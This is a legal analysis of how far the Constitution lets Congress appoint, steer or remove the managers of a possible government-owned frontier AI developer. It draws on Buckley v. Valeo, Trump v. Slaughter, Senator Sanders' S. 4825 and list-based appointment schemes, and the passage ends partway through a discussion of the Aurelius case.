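# What Role Congress Could Keep in Appointing, Removing and Supervising the Managers of a Federal AI Enterprise

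## What is a federal AI enterprise, and why would Congress want a hand in running it?

A federal AI enterprise is a frontier AI developer that the United States government owns or controls. Frontier developers are the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI models. As of December 2026, no federal AI enterprise exists, and Congress has passed no law to create one. But the President, a prominent senator and some of the companies' own executives discussed some form of public ownership in 2026. Any version that gave the government control would raise an old constitutional question about who appoints the people in charge and who can remove them. Congress would probably have to write the law that sets up the enterprise, and it would have to approve any public money the enterprise needs. Its members will therefore want a say in those decisions,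 but the Constitution allows them less of one than many people would expect.

### Three forms of federal control

The most direct form is an executive agency, which sits inside the executive branch and runs on money Congress appropriates, as NASA does. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposed roughly this, on the condition that investors first give up on the two companies. (This is Nathan E. Sanders, not the senator discussed below.) They would split each company into a research side resembling a national laboratory, with congressional oversight and pay in line with the civil service, and a computing side resembling a public utility. At most of the Energy Department's laboratories, however, the government owns the site while a contractor employs the director and staff.

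A government corporation is one that Congress creates by statute to carry out a public purpose. The usual example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, which has sold electricity since the 1930s. It has a board and customers and funds itself mainly from its revenue, but the President nominates its directors and the Senate confirms them. A government AI corporation could sell subscriptions and, if Congress allowed it, set its own pay scale for engineers.

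In the third form, the enterprise remains an ordinary company, but the government holds enough voting stock to elect most of the board, as the Treasury did at General Motors after the carmaker's 2009 bankruptcy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated a smaller government stake of 5 percent in each leading AI company, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. A stake that size would bring in money but would not let the government run the companies. A 50 percent stake with half the board seats is a borderline case, because the government could block decisions but could not outvote the other half if it were united. A "golden share", a special share that carries rights over certain company decisions, can give a government some control with almost no ownership. The Trump administration took one in U.S. Steel. Whether the corporate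 form loosens the constitutional limits is a separate question.

### What the managers would decide

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* puts less emphasis on who owns the shares than on custody of the models, authority over their release, control of access and the final right to decide. The managers of a federal AI enterprise would hold those powers day to day. They would decide whether to begin a training run, how much computing power to give it, and whether to halt it if tests turned up something alarming. They would decide whether to release a finished model to the public, to a few chosen partners or not at all. They would guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could copy and run it. They would also decide which agencies, companies and foreign governments could use the model, and for what.

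Each of these has already caused trouble, or nearly done so, with the companies in private hands. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organizations because of the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing two unnamed CNBC sources, that by July the White House was choosing which outside organizations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called the arrangement voluntary. The government also forced a temporary restriction on access to another Anthropic model, Fable 5, over a reported way of bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. In The Cairo Review's reading, officials, intelligence agencies, cloud providers and the labs improvised that decision.

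The dispute that bears most directly on control came in early 2026, when the Pentagon reportedly pushed back after Anthropic said it would support lawful national-security work except for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A private company can refuse to do work for the Pentagon. In a federal AI enterprise, that decision would fall to a federal manager, and how long the refusal lasted would depend on who could fire that manager.

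### The clauses that matter

Article II of the Constitution vests "the executive Power" in the President and requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Running a federal program is executive work, so the people who do it answer to the President. Apart from impeachment, the Constitution has no rule for dismissing them, and politicians and judges have argued since 1789 over what vesting the executive power in the President implies. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in Trump v. Slaughter that Congress generally cannot protect such officials from dismissal by the President.

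The Appointments Clause, also in Article II, governs hiring. It applies to officers of the United States, meaning people in a continuing federal position who exercise significant authority under federal law. The head of an AI agency would plainly be one. Officers come in two classes:

- A principal officer, such as a department head, takes office only if the President makes the nomination and the Senate consents.
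- An inferior officer works under a superior whom the Senate has confirmed. Congress may by law give the choice of an inferior officer to the President alone, to a department head or to a court.

Congress is not on that list, and neither are its leaders or committees. The Senate can confirm or reject a principal officer, a power known as advice and consent. The House has no part in appointments. The clause does not cover ordinary employees, who would include most of the enterprise's engineers.

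Impeachment is the only way the Constitution lets Congress itself remove an executive official. The House impeaches by a simple majority, and the Senate convicts by two-thirds of the members present. The grounds are "Treason, Bribery, or other high Crimes and Misdemeanors", which are usually understood to exclude bad judgment alone. It would be hard to remove a manager this way for releasing a dangerous model after an honest but poor reading of the test results.

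Congress must also follow a set procedure to make law, which lawyers call bicameralism and presentment. Both houses must pass the same text and send it to the President, who signs or vetoes it, and two-thirds of each house can override a veto. A one-house resolution or a letter from a committee chair does not change the law. To stop a particular release, legislators would therefore need the President's signature, a two-thirds majority in each house, or some way around the procedure, and courts have tended to reject such workarounds.

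Last, Article I bars anyone who holds federal office from sitting in Congress, so a senator could not keep the seat while serving as an officer running the enterprise. Resigning would not always make the senator eligible, because until the term they were elected to ends, the same clause bars members from taking any civil office that Congress created, or whose pay it raised, during that term.

Congress still has a great deal of power over any such enterprise. It creates the offices, defines their duties, appropriates money, and can investigate. But it does not directly control the people who hold those offices.

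### Why the question is live

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed that the public take half the stock of the largest AI companies. He argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the firms had built their models on humanity's collective work, and that voting shares and board seats would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens". His bill, S. 4825, introduced on June 18, would have a seven-member commission vote the public's shares (U.S. Congress, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, 2026). The bill had no cosponsors at that point, according to *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026), and Altman had told Sanders that he favored public equity but could not support 50 percent.

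President Trump arrived at a milder version of the same idea. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. The stakes would be voluntary, and no details were public by July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. By December 1 the government had acquired stakes in 41 companies during his second term, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026), and he had reportedly raised the idea of adding Nvidia, the AI chipmaker. The government took many of these stakes under existing statutes, such as the Defense Production Act and the CHIPS Act, as the American Action Forum pointed out in *AI*. The forum, a think tank critical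 of the whole approach, thinks a public fund holding AI shares would need new legislation. A President who wanted only the shares might well try to acquire them without new legislation.

Others want to go much further. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not be allowed to keep. When readers took this as a call for a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he meant expropriation.

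The case against public ownership comes mostly from the free-market right, though not all of it depends on free-market premises. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), objected that outright ownership and equity "partnerships" both replace competition with political judgment, and that broad taxes or general regulation could address the same concerns. The American Action Forum worried that a single owner with directors on every rival's board would have reason to manage the industry as a whole when its firms ought to be competing. Ownership also creates a conflict of interest, because it gives the government a financial reason to help the firms it is supposed to police. A 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI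 boom* (2026). David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way (Fortune, 2026).

A full government takeover of AI companies does not look close. The Cairo Review predicts that the government will tighten its control in stages while the companies stay private, reserving seizure for a crisis. One reason is that a takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. This forecast is plausible, and it is a reason to work out the law beforehand, because a Congress legislating during a crisis will copy whatever model is available.

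In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take over in January 2027. Trump keeps the veto until January 2029, so any statute creating a federal AI enterprise before then would almost certainly be a bargain between him and the Democratic majority. A majority asked to put a frontier developer under an administration it distrusts would want conditions, and a say in choosing the managers is an obvious one. Progressives are already considering how to use the federal stakes themselves as they look ahead to 2028, according to *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026). The conditions would still be in force after Trump left office, and a Democratic President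 might find them just as irksome.

### Two worries

The argument for giving Congress a role starts from the risk of one person controlling frontier AI. If the President alone can appoint and remove the managers, the President in effect decides what the models may be used for, including whether they are used against political opponents. An order to misuse an ordinary agency has to pass through many employees, some of whom will refuse, leak or resign. As AI systems do more of an agency's work, there are fewer such employees, and it matters more who controls the systems. Congress is the natural place to look for a check because it is elected separately from the President and usually has many members from both parties.

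The record on existing stakes gives this worry some support, because outsiders have a hard time seeing what the government owns and who gains from it. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that no public securities filings exist for the government's holdings in privately held companies. It also describes ethics filings showing that accounts in the President's name began buying Intel shares months after the government's stake had driven the price up sharply. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says that a trust managed by the President's children holds his assets.

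The opposite worry, that a committee of legislators would run the enterprise, is just as serious. If model weights are stolen or a model misbehaves in testing, someone may have to decide what to do within hours, and committees rarely move that fast. Members also have districts that want data centers and donors who want contracts. They would be overseeing their own decisions, which in practice means that nobody would oversee them. And if a release went badly, the President and the committee could blame each other, leaving voters unsure whom to hold responsible. These problems suggest that the constitutional rule against legislators executing the law, sometimes treated as a technicality, is also fairly good management practice.

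A person can hold both worries at once, because checking the managers is different from sharing in the management. But the most effective checks are the powers to hire and fire managers, which are the powers the Constitution least allows Congress to hold. The first question is therefore whether Congress, its leaders or its members can choose the people who run a federal AI enterprise. The second is whether Congress can dismiss them or stop the President from doing so. If the answer to both is mostly no, Congress may be left with only supervision.

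## Can congressional leaders appoint the people who run it?

Congressional leaders are barred from filling nearly every job with real power. The leading case is Buckley v. Valeo (1976), on a federal commission for which House and Senate leaders chose most of the voting members. The Supreme Court held that people chosen this way cannot exercise significant authority under federal law, and none of the eight Justices who took part defended the arrangement. Leaders may still appoint people who gather information for Congress. A federal AI enterprise would do both kinds of work, so whether leaders could fill a particular job would depend largely on which kind it involves.

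### The commission that Congress designed

In 1974 Congress created the Federal Election Commission to administer new limits on campaign money. It had six voting members, who came from three sources:

- The President pro tempore of the Senate, the senator who presides when the Vice President is absent, appointed two on the recommendation of the Senate's majority and minority leaders.
- The Speaker of the House appointed two on the recommendation of the House's majority and minority leaders.
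- The President appointed two.

None of the three could choose two members from the same party. A majority of each house then had to confirm all six members, including the President's two. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House also sat on the commission but could not vote.

This was a powerful body. It collected and published campaign finance reports, wrote regulations, and could audit and investigate. It issued advisory opinions, and the statute presumed that anyone who followed one in good faith had obeyed the law. It decided whether campaigns qualified for public money. It could sue violators without asking the Attorney General and bar a candidate who had failed to file a required report from running again for a period of years.

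The challengers, among them Senator James Buckley of New York, argued that Congress had to follow the Appointments Clause in filling the seats of a commission that enforced the law, and that its leaders could keep making appointments only if it reduced the commission's powers. The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the commission, reasoning that Congress's power to create such a body included the power to staff it.

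### Why the appointments were invalid

The Supreme Court first defined an officer of the United States as "any appointee exercising significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States". It did not define "significant", but it compared the commissioners with a first-class postmaster and the clerk of a district court, whom earlier cases had treated as inferior officers. The commissioners plainly had more power than either. They were also not ordinary employees, who work under officers, because they served fixed terms and took orders from nobody.

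Under later cases, an official can be an officer without having final authority over decisions, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026) explains. In Lucia v. SEC (2018), the Court held that administrative law judges at the Securities and Exchange Commission were officers even though the commission could review their decisions. Their authority to run hearings, rule on evidence and propose penalties was enough. A manager at an AI enterprise could therefore be an officer even if a superior had to approve every important choice.

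The Speaker and the President pro tempore could appoint members of the commission only if they counted as "Heads of Departments", who may appoint inferior officers. The Supreme Court held that they did not. It reasoned that "Departments", used alongside "Courts of Law", suggests the executive branch or something connected with it. And because the framers named the courts expressly but not Congress, the Court concluded that they must have meant to exclude Congress.

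The President's two appointments were also invalid, because the House had a vote on them and the clause lets only the Senate consent to appointments. So even if the President nominates the AI enterprise's chief executive, the statute cannot make the appointment depend on a House vote.

The Court also found support in the records of the 1787 Convention. An August draft let the Senate appoint ambassadors and Supreme Court judges, while the President appointed all other officers unless the Constitution provided otherwise. Roger Sherman of Connecticut thought this gave the President too much power. He moved to add the words "or by law", which would have let Congress arrange appointments by statute, but the Convention rejected the motion by nine states to one. The final text replaced the Senate's power to appoint with a power to refuse appointments. It gave Sherman some of what he wanted by letting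 Congress decide who would appoint inferior officers, but Congress could choose only among three recipients of that power, none of them in Congress. This history is fairly good evidence that the Convention deliberately left Congress off the list.

### Arguments for an exception

The commission also made arguments that went beyond the wording of the clause, and a Congress drafting an AI statute would probably reuse some of them.

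One argument was that Congress must be able to appoint its own officers. The Supreme Court agreed, but thought that Congress's power to hire people for legislative work does not imply a power to hire people to carry out the laws it has passed.

The commission also argued that elections justified an exception, because Congress has express power to regulate congressional elections and each house judges the elections of its own members. The Court replied that Congress has full authority over many subjects and must respect the Appointments Clause in all of them. Justice White, who wrote separately, observed that the commission's theory would let the Speaker appoint postmasters, because Congress also has power over the mail. An AI statute would probably rest on Congress's powers over commerce, spending and defense, which are no better a basis for an exception than its power over elections was.

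One argument for congressional appointments was that a commission made up of the President's appointees would have a conflict of interest, because it would police the President's own reelection campaign. The Court accepted that this worry was reasonable. But it said that people running against members of Congress had just as much reason to fear a commission loyal to Congress, and that "such fears, however rational", could not justify departing from the constitutional text.

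The case for letting Congress help choose AI managers rests on a very similar fear of a self-interested President. The Court's reasoning did not depend on the size of the danger, so it would seem to apply even if, as supporters might argue, a misused AI system could do much more damage than a biased election regulator. The present Court also seems unlikely to make the size of the danger decisive. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which concerned dismissals, the majority refused to ask whether Congress had acted reasonably in limiting the President's control.

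That left the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass the laws it needs to put federal powers into effect. The appeals court had relied on this clause, but the Supreme Court thought the lower court had asked the wrong question. Although Congress has broad power to create a commission, the issue was whether it could let its own officers choose the members. The Court compared this to a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people without a trial. Congress cannot pass one by declaring it necessary, because the Constitution forbids such laws. Congress also cannot use necessity to justify appointments that the Constitution rules out by implication.

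### What congressional appointees may still do

Some of what the commission did was lawful despite the defective appointments. The Supreme Court sorted the commission's powers into three groups and asked which ones non-officers could hold.

The first group of functions was receiving reports, publishing them and investigating facts. Congress could give this work to one of its own committees, so its appointees could do it too. The second was rulemaking and similar administration, including advisory opinions and decisions about who qualified for public funds. The Court reserved this work for officers because each function was a significant governmental duty under a public law, even though it described the work as "more legislative and judicial in nature" than enforcement. The third was enforcement, above all the choice of whether to sue. Congressional appointees could not do this work because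 a lawsuit is the final remedy when somebody breaks a law, so bringing one is part of the President's duty to execute the laws.

The sorting follows a general rule that people who are not officers may help with functions Congress could carry out itself, or may work in areas far enough from administering and enforcing the law. The Court gave no example of such an area, so a lawyer trying to justify appointments by congressional leaders would start there.

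Fifty years later the sorting still stands, with one change of emphasis. In *Slaughter* the Supreme Court described the power to flesh out a statute through rules as "executive through and through", which rules out any claim by Congress that rulemaking is partly its own. The Court also cited *Buckley* to confirm that Congress may set up bodies to assist with its own functions, but it listed investigating businesses for compliance with the law among the Federal Trade Commission's executive powers. A congressional appointee can therefore investigate an AI enterprise to help Congress legislate, but collecting evidence for a prosecution would be much harder to defend.

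The Supreme Court treated the commission's past acts as valid, even though its members had held their seats unlawfully. Chief Justice Burger objected that nobody could know which acts the Court was ratifying.

The Court also let the commission keep working for up to 30 days so that Congress could fix the law. Congress later amended the statute to meet the Court's objections, according to the encyclopedia entry *Buckley v. Valeo 424 U.S. 1 (1976)*.

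### The same sorting for an AI enterprise

*Buckley* dealt with a regulator, which tells other people what to do, whereas the managers of a federal AI enterprise would spend much of their time running the enterprise's own machines. Someone might argue that this is a business activity, far enough from administering the law for Congress to appoint them.

I do not need to look far for the answer, since the postmaster and the court clerk in *Buckley* mostly ran operations too.

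*The Test for Determining "Officer" Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025), legal guidance for the executive branch from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, cites an even older example. In 1823 Chief Justice Marshall held that the Army's "agent of fortifications" was an officer because the duties were important. Running something important for the government therefore seems to be enough to make someone an officer.

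No court has applied the test to an AI developer. The table gives the likely results for seven tasks.

| Task | Could a congressional appointee do it? | How certain is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a risk assessment for Congress and the public | Yes | Clear |
| Issuing a risk rating that has automatic legal effects | No | Clear |
| Approving a model's release | No | Clear for private developers' models, slightly arguable for the enterprise's own |
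| Setting access rules | No | Clear |
| Starting or halting a training run | Probably not | Arguable |
| Signing compute contracts | Probably not | Arguable |
| Suing a licensee | No | Clear |

**Risk assessments.** The first two rows differ only in the legal effect of the result. The Congressional Research Service describes a relevant case, Kennedy v. Braidwood Management (2025), about a task force that recommends health screenings and other preventive care. Its members were employees rather than officers when its recommendations were only advice. In 2010 Congress required private insurers to cover some of the recommended services, which gave the members significant authority and made them officers, even though the Secretary of Health and Human Services could block a recommendation before it took effect.

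A panel chosen by congressional leaders to test the enterprise's models for dangerous abilities could publish whatever it finds. But if the statute forbids the release of any model the panel rates as dangerous, the panel becomes a regulator, and letting an executive official overrule it would not solve the problem. It would be safer to give the rating no legal effect until a properly appointed officer adopts it.

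**Release and access.** Congressional appointees plainly cannot approve a private company's model for release, because that is licensing. A court would very likely also reserve for an officer the decision to release the enterprise's own models, since it would be a significant duty under a federal statute and nobody could reverse the consequences once a model's weights were public. This second case is a little harder, because a government that releases its own software does not order anyone to do anything, and one could describe the release as a kind of publishing.

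Access rules are an easier case, because a rule about which companies and foreign governments may use a model is ordinary rulemaking. Deciding individual applications also resembles the decisions about eligibility for public money that the Court reserved for officers in *Buckley*. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that no agency can now restrict the publication of open weights or access to a company's models, so Congress would have to explicitly grant an executive agency that authority before the rules could also cover private developers.

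Starting a training run changes nobody's legal rights, and it does not clearly fit any of the three groups. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Office of Legal Counsel exempts purely internal tasks, such as building security and plant maintenance, if they involve no significant policymaking. A technician who stops a run because a test score has crossed a written limit is doing something close to maintenance, but a manager who decides whether an alarming result justifies stopping a very expensive run is making policy and probably has to be an officer.

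**Compute contracts.** The law is unsettled on whether contracting counts as significant authority. A contract binds the government, and the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2007 that the power to sign one is significant, according to the Congressional Research Service. But many state agencies and private groups decide how to spend federal grants, and no one considers them officers. Contracts for computing power seem to be a strong case for officer status, because they would commit large sums and largely determine how big a model the enterprise could train. That argument does not extend to an employee who prepares the paperwork for a superior's decision.

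**Lawsuits.** *Buckley* makes it hard to defend letting congressional appointees sue a company that uses a model in a way its license forbids. A defender could say that such a suit is an ordinary contract dispute, whereas *Buckley* concerned suits to vindicate public rights. But the Supreme Court in *Buckley* also quoted a nineteenth-century decision that put suits involving the interests of the United States under the Attorney General's control.

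### Minor posts, temporary posts and contracts

Since the trouble comes from significant authority in a continuing position, drafters may be tempted to make the job look smaller or shorter.

Reducing a post's authority so that its holder is not an officer would not help Congress much. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, employees need no special appointment when they merely assist the superiors who hold the legal power. An engineer who was chosen by the Speaker and took instructions from the Speaker would not fit that description. *Buckley* allows people who are not officers to do legislative work, or work well removed from administering the law, but it does not let Congress fill every post below the level of an officer.

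Making the post temporary would probably not let congressional leaders fill it. In 1890 the Court held that a merchant brought in to value goods for a single customs dispute was not an officer. Following that example, a statute might have congressional leaders name a new panel for each model, which would approve or reject the release and then dissolve. But in the Office of Legal Counsel's view, Congress could not avoid the Appointments Clause by letting an important office expire and then renewing it, and one factor is whether the same duties continue with little interruption. Frontier developers now release models every few months, so one panel would follow another with hardly a gap. Even a truly temporary panel would run into *Buckley*'s limit on what people who are not officers may do.

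The remaining option is to create no office and hire a contractor to run the enterprise, as the Energy Department does at most of its laboratories. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Officers of the United States Within the Meaning of the Appointments Clause* (2007) treats any continuing position with a share of the government's sovereign power as an office. According to the Congressional Research Service, the opinion also warned that Congress could not contract out the supervision of the Justice Department and then claim that there was no Attorney General to appoint. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the clause reaches people who wield significant authority without holding an office established by law. As of May 2026, litigation over Elon Musk's role in the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, was raising that question. Hiring a contractor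 would be fairly safe legally if it took instructions from a Senate-confirmed official, but the arrangement would probably not hold up in court if congressional leaders selected the contractor to make the decisions itself.

The category of officers could also grow. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have suggested that it should include every federal civil official with responsibility for an ongoing statutory duty, however minor. The Office of Legal Counsel rejected this reading, partly because it could change how the government hires a large part of its workforce. If a majority of the Court adopted it, even a panel that only published risk assessments might need a different method of appointment. In 1976, Justice White thought that the election commissioners might remain officers even if they only collected and published reports, because they served fixed terms and neither the President nor Congress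 could remove them. He had no such doubt about the House's and Senate's own officers, who had done that work for years. Congressional leaders who want to choose the people who report on the enterprise would be safest putting them on Congress's own staff.

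## How far can Congress steer the President's choice of managers?

Congress can set qualifications for an office, and the Senate can reject any nominee. But Congress very probably cannot make the President choose from names its leaders supply. Senator Sanders' bill, S. 4825, would fill every seat on its governing commission from such names.

### The commission in S. 4825

The bill before the U.S. Congress would put the public's shares in the AI companies into a trust fund. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, housed in the Treasury Department, would run the fund, cast all its votes and place as many representatives on each company's board as the shares could elect. The President would appoint the seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, but would have to pick each one from a congressional leader's list.

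| Seat | Who submits the list | Committee whose leaders that person must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Chairperson | Senate Majority Leader | None |
| Vice-Chairperson | Speaker of the House | None |
| Labor representative | Senate Majority Leader | Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions |
| Manager of a pension or similar fund | Speaker of the House | House Ways and Means |
| AI specialist | Senate Majority Leader | Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
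| Privacy specialist | Speaker of the House | House Judiciary |
| Public safety or national security representative | Senate Majority Leader | Senate Armed Services |

Once a leader submits a list, the President has 30 days to nominate someone from it. Commissioners serve five years, and no more than four may belong to one party. They may not hold shares in the companies, may not have worked for one in the previous two years, and may not work for one for five years after they leave.

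The bill also lets the President remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission in *Slaughter*. Similar clauses at dozens of other agencies are now in doubt, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), and this one would probably fail too.

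The lists matter more without that protection. A President could dismiss a commissioner over a policy disagreement, but would have to choose the replacement from another list by the same leader, because the bill fills a vacancy in the same way as the original seat.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes the nominees as coming from "a list of bipartisan names provided by Congress", which overstates the minority's role in the bill. The Speaker and the Senate Majority Leader, who both lead majorities, submit the lists. Minority leaders submit none, and the senior minority member of a committee is only consulted, on five of the seven seats. Both list-makers were Republicans when Sanders introduced the bill, and both will be Democrats from January 2027. The party limit does not guarantee the minority any seats,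 because independents who side with the majority, as Sanders does with the Democrats, could fill the three seats that the majority party cannot hold.

### A list with one name on it

The bill does not say how many names a list must contain. A Majority Leader could therefore send the White House a single name for chairperson, and the President would have 30 days to nominate that person. The leader would in effect make the choice, and the President would only pass it on to the Senate. *Buckley* bars congressional leaders from appointing officials with this much power, so they probably could not do so indirectly through a one-name list.

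Judges and government lawyers generally prefer a reading that keeps a statute constitutional, so a court might try to uphold the clause by reading "selected from a list" to require a real choice. But a leader could meet that requirement by listing two names, one plainly unsuitable.

The leaders could also keep seats empty. The President's 30 days start only when a list arrives, and the bill sets no deadline for sending one, so a Speaker who preferred a weak commission could delay sending a list.

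The bill's supporters could make two reasonable arguments for the list, but both would probably fail. The first is that the full Senate votes on every commissioner. However, the Appointments Clause treats nomination and consent as separate steps, and a Senate vote supplies only consent. The second is that a list is a form of the Senate "Advice" mentioned in the clause, but advice that the President must follow is an instruction. Justice Kennedy, writing for himself and two others in Public Citizen v. Department of Justice (1989), said that neither the Senate nor Congress as a whole has any role in choosing the nominee. His concurrence does not bind later courts, but it follows the clause's text closely.

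In practice, the separation also makes clear who is responsible for a bad nomination. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that the blame would fall on the President "singly and absolutely". If the Majority Leader gave the President only one name for chairperson of the AI commission, and that person turned out to be incompetent, the President could fairly blame the Majority Leader. The Speaker's three lists are harder still to defend, because the House has no part in appointments.

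The 30-day deadline is weak for a different reason. Chief Justice Marshall wrote in Marbury v. Madison (1803) that nomination is the President's own act and "completely voluntary". A court is unlikely to order a President to nominate anyone, and S. 4825 attaches no consequence to missing the date.

### The Justice Department's objections and the best defense

The Justice Department has objected even to lists with several names. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Common Legislative Encroachments On Executive Branch Authority* (1989) called them an unconstitutional attempt to share a power that belongs to the President alone. It also argued that whoever draws up a binding list exercises significant authority and so must be a properly appointed officer. No Speaker or Majority Leader could meet that condition. The office thought lists from state governors or private people had the same defect.

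This is the view of the President's own lawyers, who have an interest in the answer. The memo is also no longer the formal guidance of the Office of Legal Counsel, which replaced it with *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress* (1996), citing later Supreme Court decisions and some differences in approach. In the 1996 memo, the office still agreed with many of the earlier conclusions. It also stated that Congress may not give executive power to itself, its members or its agents.

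The best defense of lists starts from Congress's power to create an office and say who is qualified to hold it. Congress has done this since 1789, when it required the Attorney General to be "learned in the law". Every such rule narrows the President's choice. If Congress may limit the choice to lawyers, the argument goes, it may also limit it to people on a list.

This argument has some historical support, because Congress has used binding lists for federal posts before. When it created the Railroad Labor Board in 1920, it required the President to fill three seats from at least six people nominated by railroad workers, and three more from nominees of the railroad companies. The Senate confirmed the members. However, outside groups drew up those lists, rather than members of Congress.

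The Supreme Court indicated in Myers v. United States (1926), a case about removal, that Congress may set reasonable qualifications as long as they do not restrict the President so much that they become "in effect legislative designation". A one-name list is plainly legislative designation. A list of ten would leave the President some discretion, and a court would find it harder to say where the limit falls.

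A longer list would probably still be invalid if the President had no way around it, because the number of names is only part of the problem. Congress has to enact a qualification as a law, and anyone who acquires the right experience can meet it. With a list, one leader names particular people years later, without a vote or a presidential signature, and so in effect amends the eligibility rules each time a seat opens.

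The closest ruling supports the same conclusion. In Hechinger v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority (1994), a federal appeals court struck down a board whose members came from congressional lists, though it did so because the board acted as Congress's agent.

Sanders could drop the lists and still achieve most of their purpose, because his bill already requires experience in managing funds, governing AI and protecting privacy, and limits each party to four seats. Congress has long used such requirements and Presidents have usually followed them, although the 1989 memo considered party limits unconstitutional too.

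### Lists that leave the President a way out

Two existing laws use congressional lists of candidates but leave the President some choice. One covers the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The other covers the board that supervises Puerto Rico's finances.

| | Who makes the list | Minimum length | Can the President choose someone else? | Does the Senate vote? |
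|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comptroller General | A ten-member congressional commission | Three names | Yes in practice, as in 2026 | Always |
| Puerto Rico board, six of seven seats | Leaders of both parties in both houses | Three or four names | Yes | Only if the President goes outside the list |
| S. 4825, all seven seats | Senate Majority Leader and Speaker | None | No | Always |

A commission created in 1980 recommends at least three candidates for Comptroller General to the President, who may ask for more names. Its members are the main party leaders of both houses, the Senate's President pro tempore, and the senior members from each party on two oversight committees, according to Roll Call's *GAO chief’s pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025). GAO's *Comptroller General* records that Presidents and the Senate followed the process in 1981, 1998 and 2010.

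The commission that recommends candidates for Comptroller General has been slow. It took more than a year to make its recommendations after a Comptroller General retired in 1996, and more than two years after the next vacancy, in 2008. Party disputes also got in the way. In 2010 Democratic leaders sent President Obama four names without the signatures of the commission's Republicans, who thought one candidate, the Harvard professor Linda Bilmes, was too partisan, according to Roll Call's *List of GAO Finalists Goes to White House* (2010). Obama chose another of the four, Gene Dodaro.

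The bipartisan process for choosing GAO's chief broke down in November 2026, as Krawzak (2026) reported on November 13 in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*. Three days later, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, for the 15-year term. GAO can sue the administration for illegally withholding money, and Ueland's office has disputed GAO's findings on that subject, according to Rosenberg (2026) in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*. A Senate committee aide said the nomination had bypassed the bipartisan process, Heckman (2026) reported in *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*. A Senate committee had nevertheless advanced the nomination by December 1.

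The 1980 commission cannot stop a President who ignores it, but the Senate can. Senators could announce that they will confirm only people on the commission's list. That would be lawful, because each senator may vote no for any reason, and it would bind the President about as tightly as S. 4825 tries to, but only for as long as a majority held to it. Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*, reports that Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, has committed a Democratic majority to a bipartisan selection process. The same approach would work for an AI commission, including for names that the Speaker suggested, if the Senate were willing to insist on them.

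The Puerto Rico law encourages the President to choose board members from congressional leaders' lists by letting those candidates take office faster, without a Senate vote. According to the U.S. Code's *Financial Oversight and Management Board*, the President picks one of the seven members freely, and congressional leaders submit lists for the other six. Each list has at least three names, except the Senate Majority Leader's list for two seats, which has at least four. Minority leaders control two of the six seats. If the President rejects the first names, leaders may add more. The President may also choose someone who isn't on a list if the Senate consents.

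### Why Aurelius did not settle the matter

After the Puerto Rico board took the island's government into bankruptcy proceedings, several creditors argued that the board's members held office unlawfully because the Senate had never confirmed them. A federal appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Financial Oversight and Management Board for Puerto Rico v. Aurelius Investment, LLC* (2020), and no Justice dissented from the result.

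The Court held that the Appointments Clause covers every officer of the United States, including those who work in Puerto Rico. But it held that the board's members were not such officers, because their duties were mainly local. Puerto Rico paid the board's costs, and the board's subpoenas relied on Puerto Rican law and courts. The board worked on the island's budget and debts and represented the island's government in bankruptcy court.

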